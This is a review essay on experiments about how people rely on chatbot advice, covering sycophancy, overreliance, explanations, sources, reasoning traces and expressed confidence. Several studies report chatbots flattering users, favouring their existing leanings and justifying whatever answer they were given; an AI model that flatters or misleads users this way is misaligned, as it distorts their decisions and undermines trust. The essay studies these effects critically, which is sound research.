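The obvious worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or supply arguments for the view its user already holds. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the leaning than one that opposed it. If participants had accepted these considerations uncritically, they would have moved further in the direction they already leaned, whether that was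 giving more of the money or keeping more of it.

The ordinary chat brought people leaning in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their choices differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary). The chat narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each side moving by a similar amount. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. On tasks with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the chat than without one.

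Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. The gap instead narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. For three yes-or-no tasks, the survey asked about people's certainty rather than their choices. Measured that way, the gap still narrowed, by 0.13 standard deviations.

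With the more sycophantic chatbot, the narrowing fell to 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by two opposing forces. A person who leans one way has probably overlooked some considerations on the other side, so hearing one of them may move her more than hearing another argument for what she already thinks. But agreement and encouragement push her further the way she already leans.

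The ordinary chatbot mentioned a given opposing consideration in roughly a quarter of conversations, which was apparently enough to outweigh its encouragement. The more sycophantic chatbot did so in only about 15% and flattered people more, so the effects of the opposing considerations and the encouragement roughly cancelled out.

Other explanations fit the results less well. If flattery had made people suspicious, more of it should have moved them further from their leanings. If they had only benefited from a few extra minutes of thought, the two chatbots should have had about the same effect. Across the tasks, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how far choices moved than the amount of agreement or flattery. This suggests that people were responding to the content of the chatbot's replies and not just to their manner.

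The result may also hold for models other than the two in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all of which gave more supporting than opposing considerations. None was as one-sided as the deliberately sycophantic chatbots, which participants rated slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary ones. Companies may therefore have little to gain from more flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less.

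The design probably made participants more thoughtful than usual, because they had to commit to a leaning before they saw any advice and those with the most engaged conversations earned a bonus. A narrower gap also isn't always an improvement, since nobody can say that a person who sent the stranger less money after a chat made a better decision. For tasks that depend on preferences, the main evidence of improvement is that people felt more certain they had chosen well. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did, while apparently reducing errors less. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that sycophancy may do more harm on questions that touch people's identity or self-image.

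### Admired advice that left donations unchanged

People can think highly of a model's advice without doing anything differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a real lottery for £97, asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Participants decided alone or after a text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The researchers truthfully told those who chatted which kind of adviser they had, but 36% of those who talked to a person didn't believe it.

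Participants rated the model as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The model was also more sycophantic, affirming what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. They were £25.8 after a chat with the model, £28.3 after a chat with a person and £30.4 with no advice.

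The gap between suggested and actual donations is a good reason not to infer reliance from trust. When the model suggested an amount, it suggested £36.7 on average, about £11 more than the average donation in that group. Many people probably heard the suggestion and decided for themselves how much to give.

The evidence for no effect is fairly weak, though. Donations were £4.6 lower with the model than with no advice, and Maier and colleagues calculate that the data were only 2.4 times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. The model also accommodated people's own plans in the chats. Its suggestions there were almost the same as those of the human advisers, which averaged £35.9, although it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when asked directly how to split the money, outside any conversation with a participant. The experiment therefore provides little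 evidence about what people would do if an adviser they admired pressed them to change their minds.

### Familiar biases with a model at hand

In a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested whether access to a model reduces well-known biases (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group worked without a model. A second could chat with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 if they wished, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to send a message, but their version was instructed to ask questions that prompted reflection instead of giving answers.

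For each bias, BIT randomly varied a detail that should not have affected the decision and measured how much it changed people's choices. In the sunk-cost scenario, for example, a volunteer has booked a hotel room for a meeting and then hears of a better room that is free. The free room is the better choice whether she has already paid the hotel $30 or $300. The table compares people who had no model with those who had to consult the ordinary version.

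| Bias | Detail that varied | Effect without the model | Effect with a required chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | How much the volunteer had already paid | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver's safer route happened to go badly | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | A random number shown before guessing daily births in the US | about 24,000 births | about 2,000 births |
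| Decoy effect | An inferior third magazine subscription | about 10 points | about 30 points |

Three of the biases shrank, but the decoy effect roughly tripled. In the decoy scenario, people chose between a cheap online subscription and an expensive one that also included the print edition. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription at the same high price, which nobody has a reason to buy but makes the full package look like a bargain. When BIT tried it out, the chatbot could correctly identify the print-only option as a decoy that pushes people towards the full package. It then recommended the full package anyway, because that package compared well with the decoy.

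The version that encouraged reflection did not significantly reduce any of the first three biases. The model seems to have improved people's decisions by giving them good answers rather than by getting them to reason better. At the end, BIT removed the model and gave everyone one new decoy scenario and one new sunk-cost scenario. The groups did not differ significantly, so a few minutes with the model had no detectable effect, good or bad, on how people handled similar decisions without it.

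These results are less certain than the size of the trial suggests, because many people quit when they had to use the model. Of those who started the survey, 94% finished in the group without the model, compared with 70% in the group with a required chat and 65% in the group with the reflective version. Those who stayed differed from those who left, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. BIT calculated that the effects could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who left.

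### What users don't know, and what averages hide

The checking rule is only as good as the user's estimate of a, and users seldom know a for the kind of question they are asking. Lijo notes that the error rate "is not printed on the model". A worker would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that errors occur in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, the threshold in his example. Hardly anyone checks that many before trusting a chatbot.

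Everyday experience is a poor substitute because people often don't find out about the errors. Lijo describes two analysts who use a model to draft a brief with figures from company filings. One reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The other compares it with the filings, takes 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures. The first analyst knows she finished quickly, but she may never learn about the wrong figures. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study also had trouble telling a bad adviser from a good one when they got no feedback.

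Trusting a model too much also tends to be worse than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose up to 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the errors that slip through, while one who believes they are ten times more common loses only about seven minutes to unnecessary checking. So people who are unsure how reliable a model is have a reason to check somewhat more than their best guess would suggest.

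Even a correct estimate of a model's accuracy can mislead if it averages over different kinds of questions. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on common questions, which make up nine-tenths of what a user asks, and 60% of the time on the rest. It is then right about 95% of the time overall. If she uses that average, with V = $0.20 and d = 0.5 as before, she will value every check at half a cent. But a check is worth a tenth of a cent on a common question and four cents on a less common one. She will check too little where the model is weak, and because her overall results are good, she will see no reason to change.

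The film questions in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments are an extreme case, since users could have learned almost nothing from their general experience with chatbots about how accurate the answers to such detailed questions would be. BIT's trial may show a milder form of the same problem, since someone who learned to trust the model on sunk costs would have had no warning that its advice about subscriptions was muddled.

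Advice can also lead people to make worse decisions even when they know exactly how reliable it is. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this for an ideally rational person who receives free advice and then chooses how much further information to pay for. In their example, a patient has one of three conditions, and treatment helps a little in the first, does harm in the second and helps a lot in the third. Without advice, the doctor orders tests. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though the tests would have led to better treatment decisions on average. She weighs that benefit against what the tests cost her, so skipping them isn't careless. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of harm can occur only when there are three or more possible conditions.

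The person who decides whether to check is often not the one who loses most from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller version of the checking rule, which also counts the effort of redoing the task and the chance that the worker gets it right the second time. In the paper's example, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her employer, who gives her effort only 30% of the weight she gives it. She can therefore reasonably skip a check that her employer would want.

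Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check the model's work and the other to hand it over unchecked. For some workers, a more accurate model can lower the value of their work to the employer, because it gives them a good reason to stop checking.

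## The case that the experiments do not yet show a change in thinking

A reader can accept all the results of the experiments on faulty advice and still call claim C speculative, because the researchers recorded what people answered, and claim C is about how much they checked and worked out beforehand. A participant who copies a wrong answer after two minutes of careful reading is recorded the same way as one who copies it at a glance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of overreliance research generally, that measures based on outcomes cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

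Critics who make this argument can suspect that most people think little about puzzles and trivia with or without a chatbot, and still ask for evidence that the chatbot changes how much they think.

### How many right answers the faulty chatbot cost

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who opened the chat followed its faulty advice about 80% of the time. But people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, often with the same tempting answer the faulty chatbot recommended.

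The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a loss of 14.3 percentage points. That loss is an average over all faulty trials, and participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If a chat that stayed closed had no effect, the whole loss came from the trials on which someone opened it:

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27

So for every 100 faulty trials on which a participant opened the chat, the bad advice cost about 27 right answers on balance. In most of the other 53 cases where participants followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway. (Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18 to 36, and the true range is probably wider because each participant answered several puzzles.)

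A loss of 27 right answers in 100 is still large. Participants who opened the chat gave its wrong answer on 80 of the 100 trials, so they were right on at most 20. Adding back the 27 gives at most 47 right answers without the chatbot, so the faulty advice lost them more than half. If they were about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, they would have got 46 right on their own, and the loss was 59%. They may not have been as good, since people who enjoy effortful thinking less opened the chat more often, but the conclusion that they lost more than half doesn't depend on this assumption.

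The assumption about the closed chat matters more, because Nave argues that merely having a chatbot available changes how people think. If so, participants who left it closed may also have tried less hard, and the loss on opened trials would be smaller than 27. In Study 2, participants who used the chat at most once did about as well as people did unaided. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is a weak check because these participants had chosen to avoid the chat.

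The same calculation for accurate advice gives a gain of about 46 right answers per 100 trials in which people opened the chat (25.2 ÷ 0.544). Assuming equal ability, accurate advice corrected about 85% of the answers that would have been wrong, and faulty advice spoiled 59% of those that would have been right. Both figures would be 100% if everyone who opened the chat had copied its answer. When the advice was faulty, people who could solve the puzzle themselves still gave the right answer about four times in ten, so some of them were presumably comparing the chatbot's answer with their own.

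None of these figures measures thinking. Participants may have missed some of the 27 right answers because they never looked at the puzzle, and others because they read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Some people may also have copied a wrong answer in five seconds when, without the chatbot, they would have struggled for a minute and reached the same wrong answer. They would have thought less with no change in their score. So the number of people who thought less could be higher or lower than 27 in 100.

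### Labels that depend on the right answer

Shaw and Nave define surrender and offloading by whether a person's own reasoning stays active, but they count cases of each by the final answer. They expect surrender to have other signs, such as shorter justifications, but don't use them in the count. They can't apply either label on accurate trials, because careful and careless users give the same answer.

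Their result on time pressure shows how this can mislead. They report that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading. Under the limit, offloading fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, but failed overrides (rejecting the chatbot's answer for a different wrong one) rose by about eight points to 13.8%, so surrender itself can have risen by only about four points. Hurried participants rejected bad advice nearly as often as the others did, but they were much worse at then finding the right answer, as one would expect with only 30 seconds to solve a puzzle.

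The link between intelligence and offloading has a similar problem. A person counts as offloading only if they solve the puzzle, so people who are better at puzzles will score higher on offloading even if they are no more inclined to question a chatbot.

Shaw and Nave also point to what they call a dose–response relationship, in which participants' accuracy tracked the chatbot's more closely the more often they used the chat. But participants chose how often to use it, whereas in a drug trial researchers assign the doses. In Study 2, those who used the chat at least twice trusted AI more than those who avoided it (4.44 versus 3.45 on the trust questionnaire) and enjoyed effortful thinking slightly less. Also, the accuracy of anyone who followed the chatbot's advice would track the chatbot's, whatever their reason for following it.

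The same goes for their headline effect size. Across the three studies, participants had about 16 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This is a good measure of how much their answers depended on the chatbot, but a person who always trusted it for excellent reasons would produce an even larger effect.

### Errors that nobody had reason to expect

Participants who knew ChatGPT from everyday use had little reason to expect it to fail on half of a set of short puzzles. They may have checked its answers so little because they reasonably expected it to be reliable, even though it was not in the laboratory.

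The artificial error rate also makes the harm look more common than it would be in ordinary use. If the chatbot had been wrong on five of every 100 puzzles that people brought to it, and people had behaved the same way, they would have lost one or two right answers to bad advice and gained about 44 from good advice. But people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as research on automation complacency suggests. The experiments can't show what share people would catch outside the laboratory.

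Marcoccia and colleagues, by contrast, made the advice wrong almost every time. They recognise that following AI advice is hard to interpret as a loss of judgement because it is usually rational. They say their questions "remove this confound by design".

When advice is usually good, saying "I don't know" less often might be a reasonable trade for more right answers. The design partly rules out this explanation, because the advice was nearly always wrong and participants' accuracy fell. But nobody had warned them about the advice. However often it was wrong, they hadn't necessarily reasoned badly by trusting it, any more than someone who misses a train because the station clock is slow.

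Participants had some grounds for trusting the advice. They didn't know which model they were using, but GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on all but the hardest question. A participant who assumed the advice came from a model like these would have expected it to be right fairly often. She could then sensibly give up even a correct answer. If she is 60% sure of her memory of a film and thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, switching gives her, by her own estimate, a better chance of being right.

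The confidence ratings also support this case. In the paid conditions of Study 2, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If we read that as a probability, they expected to gain nearly five cents per answer, so they were right to answer rather than say "I don't know". They were too confident, but the experiment doesn't show whether a careful person with the same information would have been less so.

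Marcoccia and colleagues are more cautious about the cause than about the effect. They suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer available may make committing to one seem easier, or that fluent text may suppress the doubt that normally makes people pause. Only the last is clearly a change in how people monitor their own thinking. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere.

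A useful test would tell participants the adviser's true error rate, or let them discover it, and see whether they still defer. Jones and colleagues came closest when they told some participants the correct answer after each discussion, and those participants became much harder for a bad adviser to persuade. Shaw and Nave's third study combined feedback with pay, so it can't show which one led participants to reject more bad advice. The difference matters because pay would work by drawing out effort that participants had been holding back, while feedback would work by giving them information about the chatbot that they had lacked. Marcoccia and colleagues varied pay without feedback and found modest effects. In their Study 3, for instance, people asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of six questions when money was at stake and 5.27 when it wasn't. Feedback may therefore explain much of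 the effect in Shaw and Nave's study, but the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

The tasks also differ from most decisions. Someone choosing a job or a treatment seldom has one right answer or a quick way to check it. Advice about a job takes longer to check, which could make people defer to the model more and also make deferring more reasonable. But they will probably care more about the result and have views of their own. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the Cognitive Reflection Test captures "a specific form of cognition" and call for field experiments on matters such as financial and health advice.

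### Measuring good reliance

To say that people rely too much on AI, researchers need a standard for the right amount. Usually, the standard is that people should follow an AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this standard mixes up two difficulties, knowing how often the AI is right and telling which of its answers are right. The standard also treats all mistakes alike, whether the person's own judgement was about as good as the AI's or far better.

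They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. When the two agree, nobody can tell which she followed. They then compare her score with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 of them routine and 40 unusual. The AI is right on 90% of the routine questions and 40% of the unusual ones, and the person is right on the rest.

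| What the person does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 30 |
| Always follows the AI | 70 |
| Follows the AI on routine questions only | 78 |
| Follows it on all 60 routine questions and 10 unusual ones | 76 |
| Follows it on 70 questions picked at random | 58 |

Guo and colleagues call the score of the better of the two fixed policies the rational baseline, which is 70 here. The rational benchmark is the best score possible with the information available, which is 78. The appropriate reliance level is the one that achieves this score, 60%. At that level, the person still follows six wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. By the usual standard these are 22 errors of reliance, although nobody with her information could have done better.

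Suppose someone follows the AI on 70 questions chosen at random and scores 58. She relies on it a little too much, but that accounts for only two of the 20 points she loses, because a person who followed it equally often and chose the questions well would score 76. Guo and colleagues call these two points reliance loss. The other 18 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions, so warning her to trust it less would help her little. To compare experiments, they also divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is eight points here.

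Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Performance suffered mostly because people accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten nearly everything they did. By the usual standard, that policy would count as overreliance every time the AI was wrong.

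These experiments did not use chatbots, and the benchmark is demanding, since it assumes that the decision-maker knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each situation. Still, the distinction matters for claim C, because failing to tell good answers from bad is shallow thinking only if people aren't trying, and they may instead be unable to do it.

Shaw and Nave's data do not include each participant's own answer to the same puzzle before the advice, so researchers cannot calculate these losses from them. Asking for that answer first might make people think harder than usual. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's straight away, and they found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues question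 whether the two groups performed alike, because the best achievable scores differed between them.

### Watching people while they work

Researchers can also study reliance by recording what people do before they answer. Liu and colleagues logged the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people from two universities who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how much these errors affected the final work.

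People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start, edit what they pasted and work more independently after checking the chatbot's reply. Those who let many through tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot. This behavior is better evidence of shallow processing than a final answer is, because it shows that people skipped steps that would have helped them catch the errors.

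But in one of the patterns linked to high overreliance, some participants hesitated over a reply and asked follow-up questions, then accepted the wrong information anyway. This doesn't look like surrender, because they had noticed that something might be wrong and tried to check it, although they did so by asking the same model that had made the error. Judged by outcome alone, they would still count as having surrendered.

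The logs have limits too. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set the time limit so that they would need it, which must have encouraged some of the copying. The patterns are correlations, which Liu and colleagues had to interpret using psychological theories and participants' own reports of their strategies. For example, a participant who paused for a long time before answering could have been checking carefully or thinking about something else.

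A short checking time would not be enough to establish claim C either, because people who sensibly trust a reliable tool also spend less time checking it. Researchers would need to show that people check less and work less out with a language model than they do alone. If the claim is that this is a failing, researchers would also need to show that people do this even when they have reason to expect errors and could catch them. Neither Shaw and Nave's experiments nor those by Marcoccia and colleagues show this directly.

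### How official assessments describe the evidence

Two international bodies reviewed the evidence in 2026, and both were more confident that people accept bad answers than that AI use has lasting effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, says that evidence for automation bias in tasks done with generative AI "has accumulated", but describes "major evidence gaps" on the wider question of human autonomy. It says that little research has followed people over time, especially in sustained use of chatbots, and that it can be hard to tell short-term adjustment to a new tool from a more persistent change.

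The report uses its most sceptical phrase, "highly speculative", only for effects on society as a whole, such as the possibility that many individual losses of autonomy add up to wider disruption. It would be wrong to quote the phrase as a judgement on whether chatbots affect one person's thinking.

The report's summary wording is bolder. The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard* quotes it as citing early evidence that reliance on AI tools can "weaken critical thinking skills", and Computer Weekly says the same of memory. Readers who saw only the press coverage would miss how much the report qualifies this claim. The report came out in February 2026, before Marcoccia and colleagues published their experiments.

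The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. It says that when AI replaces mental effort instead of supporting it, "it can undermine critical thinking". For this it cites a study by Gerlich, who found that people who used AI tools more often did worse on measures of critical thinking. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Gerlich surveyed people at a single time and relied on their own reports of how much they used AI. People with weaker critical thinking may simply use AI more, so the study can't show that AI caused the difference. (The panel also describes a randomised experiment on learning mathematics in schools, which is stronger evidence but about a narrower skill.)

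The United Nations panel cites Shaw and Nave only to support a more modest point, that people may "overtrust unreliable" systems. It lists effects on human flourishing and autonomy among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It calls this evidence "still emerging" and says existing studies capture snapshots but "not the cumulative trajectory". Shaw and Nave say much the same about their own experiments.

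### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the surrender account can answer the point about rationality fairly easily, since Shaw and Nave already accept that surrender can be rational. Participants could have been right to trust the chatbot, given what they knew, without thinking about the puzzles.

They can also say that outcomes matter in themselves. Nave says on Wharton Executive Education's page that when the AI is wrong, "you can end up worse than you were without it". The recalculation supports him, and people are harmed whether they copied the advice without reading it or studied it and were persuaded.

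The best argument offered for a change in thinking is that the puzzles were easy to check, so someone who could solve one alone but accepted a wrong answer probably didn't test it. This is plausible for many of the 27 lost answers, but we can't assume it for all of them. Meyer and Frederick found that people often keep the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle even when faced with arithmetic that contradicts it. A chatbot that recommends the tempting answer and explains why could keep some people from seeing that it is wrong, however long they look.

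Participants with pay and feedback rejected bad advice about twice as often, which defenders can say suggests that participants were able to do so all along. But pay and feedback also raised accuracy when participants worked without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%, a gain of 22 percentage points compared with 15 on the trials with faulty advice. Participants without pay or feedback were apparently not trying very hard even when they had no chatbot to rely on.

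## Which surface features people use to judge a model's answer

The most direct test of claim B is to change how an answer looks or sounds without changing its substance. If people rely on superficial cues, a friendlier tone or a longer explanation should change how many people accept the answer.

A feature can change how often people accept a model's answers without misleading them, so we need to know how it affects acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If a feature raises these rates to 80% and 60%, it has made people more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it instead changes them to 75% and 40%, the gap widens to 35 points, and people who rely on the feature are behaving sensibly.

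Unlike emojis, which are purely superficial, an explanation contains reasons, so someone who reads it and finds it convincing hasn't judged the answer by its appearance. Experiments on explanations therefore test claim B less cleanly than experiments on tone.

### Searching with a model

A model's plain-text answer gives people much less to judge it by than a page of ordinary search results, which lets them compare sources and see who published them. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 90 Americans choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. The last of the five pairs included a car whose cargo space the model tended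 to get wrong.

On the first four pairs of cars, people with the model were about as accurate as people with the search engine (95% and 92%) and took about half as long. On the last pair, 47% of people with the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of people with the search engine. All 27 participants who received a wrong answer from the model chose the wrong car, and all 24 who received a right answer chose the right one.

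Nobody who received the wrong answer asked again, although they had a feasible way to check it. The 11 participants who sent four or more queries all got accurate replies. People who used the model rated their results no less reliable than people who used the search engine rated theirs. But the experiment compares two whole tools, so it can't show which feature of the model's answers people trusted. The people who used the model had also just seen it handle four pairs well, which was a fair reason to expect a fifth good answer.

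### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it and whether it came with three clickable sources. Participants never learned which answers were right.

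| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw the answer alone, they agreed with more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so many participants would probably have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how much people trusted Theta, but the differences between the rows still show the effect of each feature.

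An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about five, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Participants rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost equally (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). With an explanation, they also felt surer of their answers, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from about two-thirds to 28%. In written comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, which is close to the kind of rule claim B describes.

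Some people did read the explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, put Brazil's share of the continent's population at more than two-thirds but gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million. Participants still agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and there were only three, so other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

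Sources worked differently. When an answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so anyone who opened them had a chance of discovering Theta's mistake, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they left the sources closed, and 20% if there were none. People chose whether to click, so we can't attribute the whole difference to clicking. Many people also opened a source and still got the question wrong.

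Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to check details that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants who were given the full article accepted 71.5% of the details, those given the three most relevant paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and those given an explanation written by a model accepted 86.5%.

These rates and each group's overall accuracy give a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong details. People with the full article accepted about 91% of right details and 26% of wrong ones. Those with the retrieved paragraphs accepted about 84% and 19%. Those with the explanation accepted about 98% and 60%, so they missed errors more than twice as often as people with the article. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 81% with the explanation and 86% with the article, because most details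 were right and people with the explanation accepted nearly all of those.

This is the largest effect of any explanation discussed here, but participants had an unusually good reason to trust the explanation. The instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so anyone who believed them would have taken the explanation for an independent second opinion. But the researchers had prompted the model to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes produced objections instead.

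Source text doesn't prevent overconfidence either. In an earlier fact-checking experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023) found that people who read retrieved passages were too confident in their wrong judgements, somewhat more so than people who read a model's explanation.

### When people cannot check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that participants would mostly be unable to solve. Half of the answers were right, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions, one of which included the full reasoning trace, the text that some models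 produce before they answer.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments both for and against the answer really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so it widened the gap between the two as much as the two-sided version did. "False trust", the share of accepted answers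 that were wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the difference between 58% and 47% could easily be due to chance. Giving people the case against an answer as well as the case for it is promising, but it needs a much larger test.

### Displayed reasoning and length

Displayed reasoning can also affect people who know something the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. A formula determined which candidates were good hires from their ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality fit. Participants studied ten past decisions. For each new candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again, earning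 7.5 cents for every correct decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a brief or an extensive version of the model's reasoning.

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model had the same two ratings, education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it. This gave them good reason to overrule the model more often. Agreement with the model fell from 88.7% to 77.3% among people who saw no reasoning, and fell less, to between 81% and 82%, among those who saw reasoning. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

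This is good evidence that displayed reasoning persuades people, because the reasoning could not contain information about a rating the model had never seen. The harm was small, though, and comparing the gains may overstate it. Chen and colleagues note that when the model had the same information as the participants, reasoning modestly improved accuracy, since agreeing with the model was then a good policy. People who saw reasoning therefore started with slightly higher accuracy, which could account for part of their smaller gain.

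The brief and extensive versions had about the same effect on agreement, so people in this experiment weren't simply treating longer reasoning as better. However, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The two results are compatible, because a long explanation can make people surer of an answer they would have accepted anyway.

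Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that people catch errors best in medium-length answers. They showed 24 professionals 15 model-written answers to critical-thinking questions, with an error planted in seven of the answers. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. When the answer was right, they judged it correctly between 72% and 81% of the time, whatever its length.

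The evidence for an ideal length is weak. The researchers sorted the answers into three lengths afterwards instead of writing each answer at several lengths, and there were only seven wrong answers, so each category had very few. One or two obvious errors could have produced the whole pattern. The number of errors people missed is more interesting. The researchers had changed only the conclusions, so anyone who followed the reasoning could have seen that it led to a different one.

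### Expressed confidence and doubt

People also respond to how sure an answer sounds. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its default explanations. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, roughly the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's confidence became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Relying on the wording was therefore a mistake only when it had little to do with how reliable the answer was.

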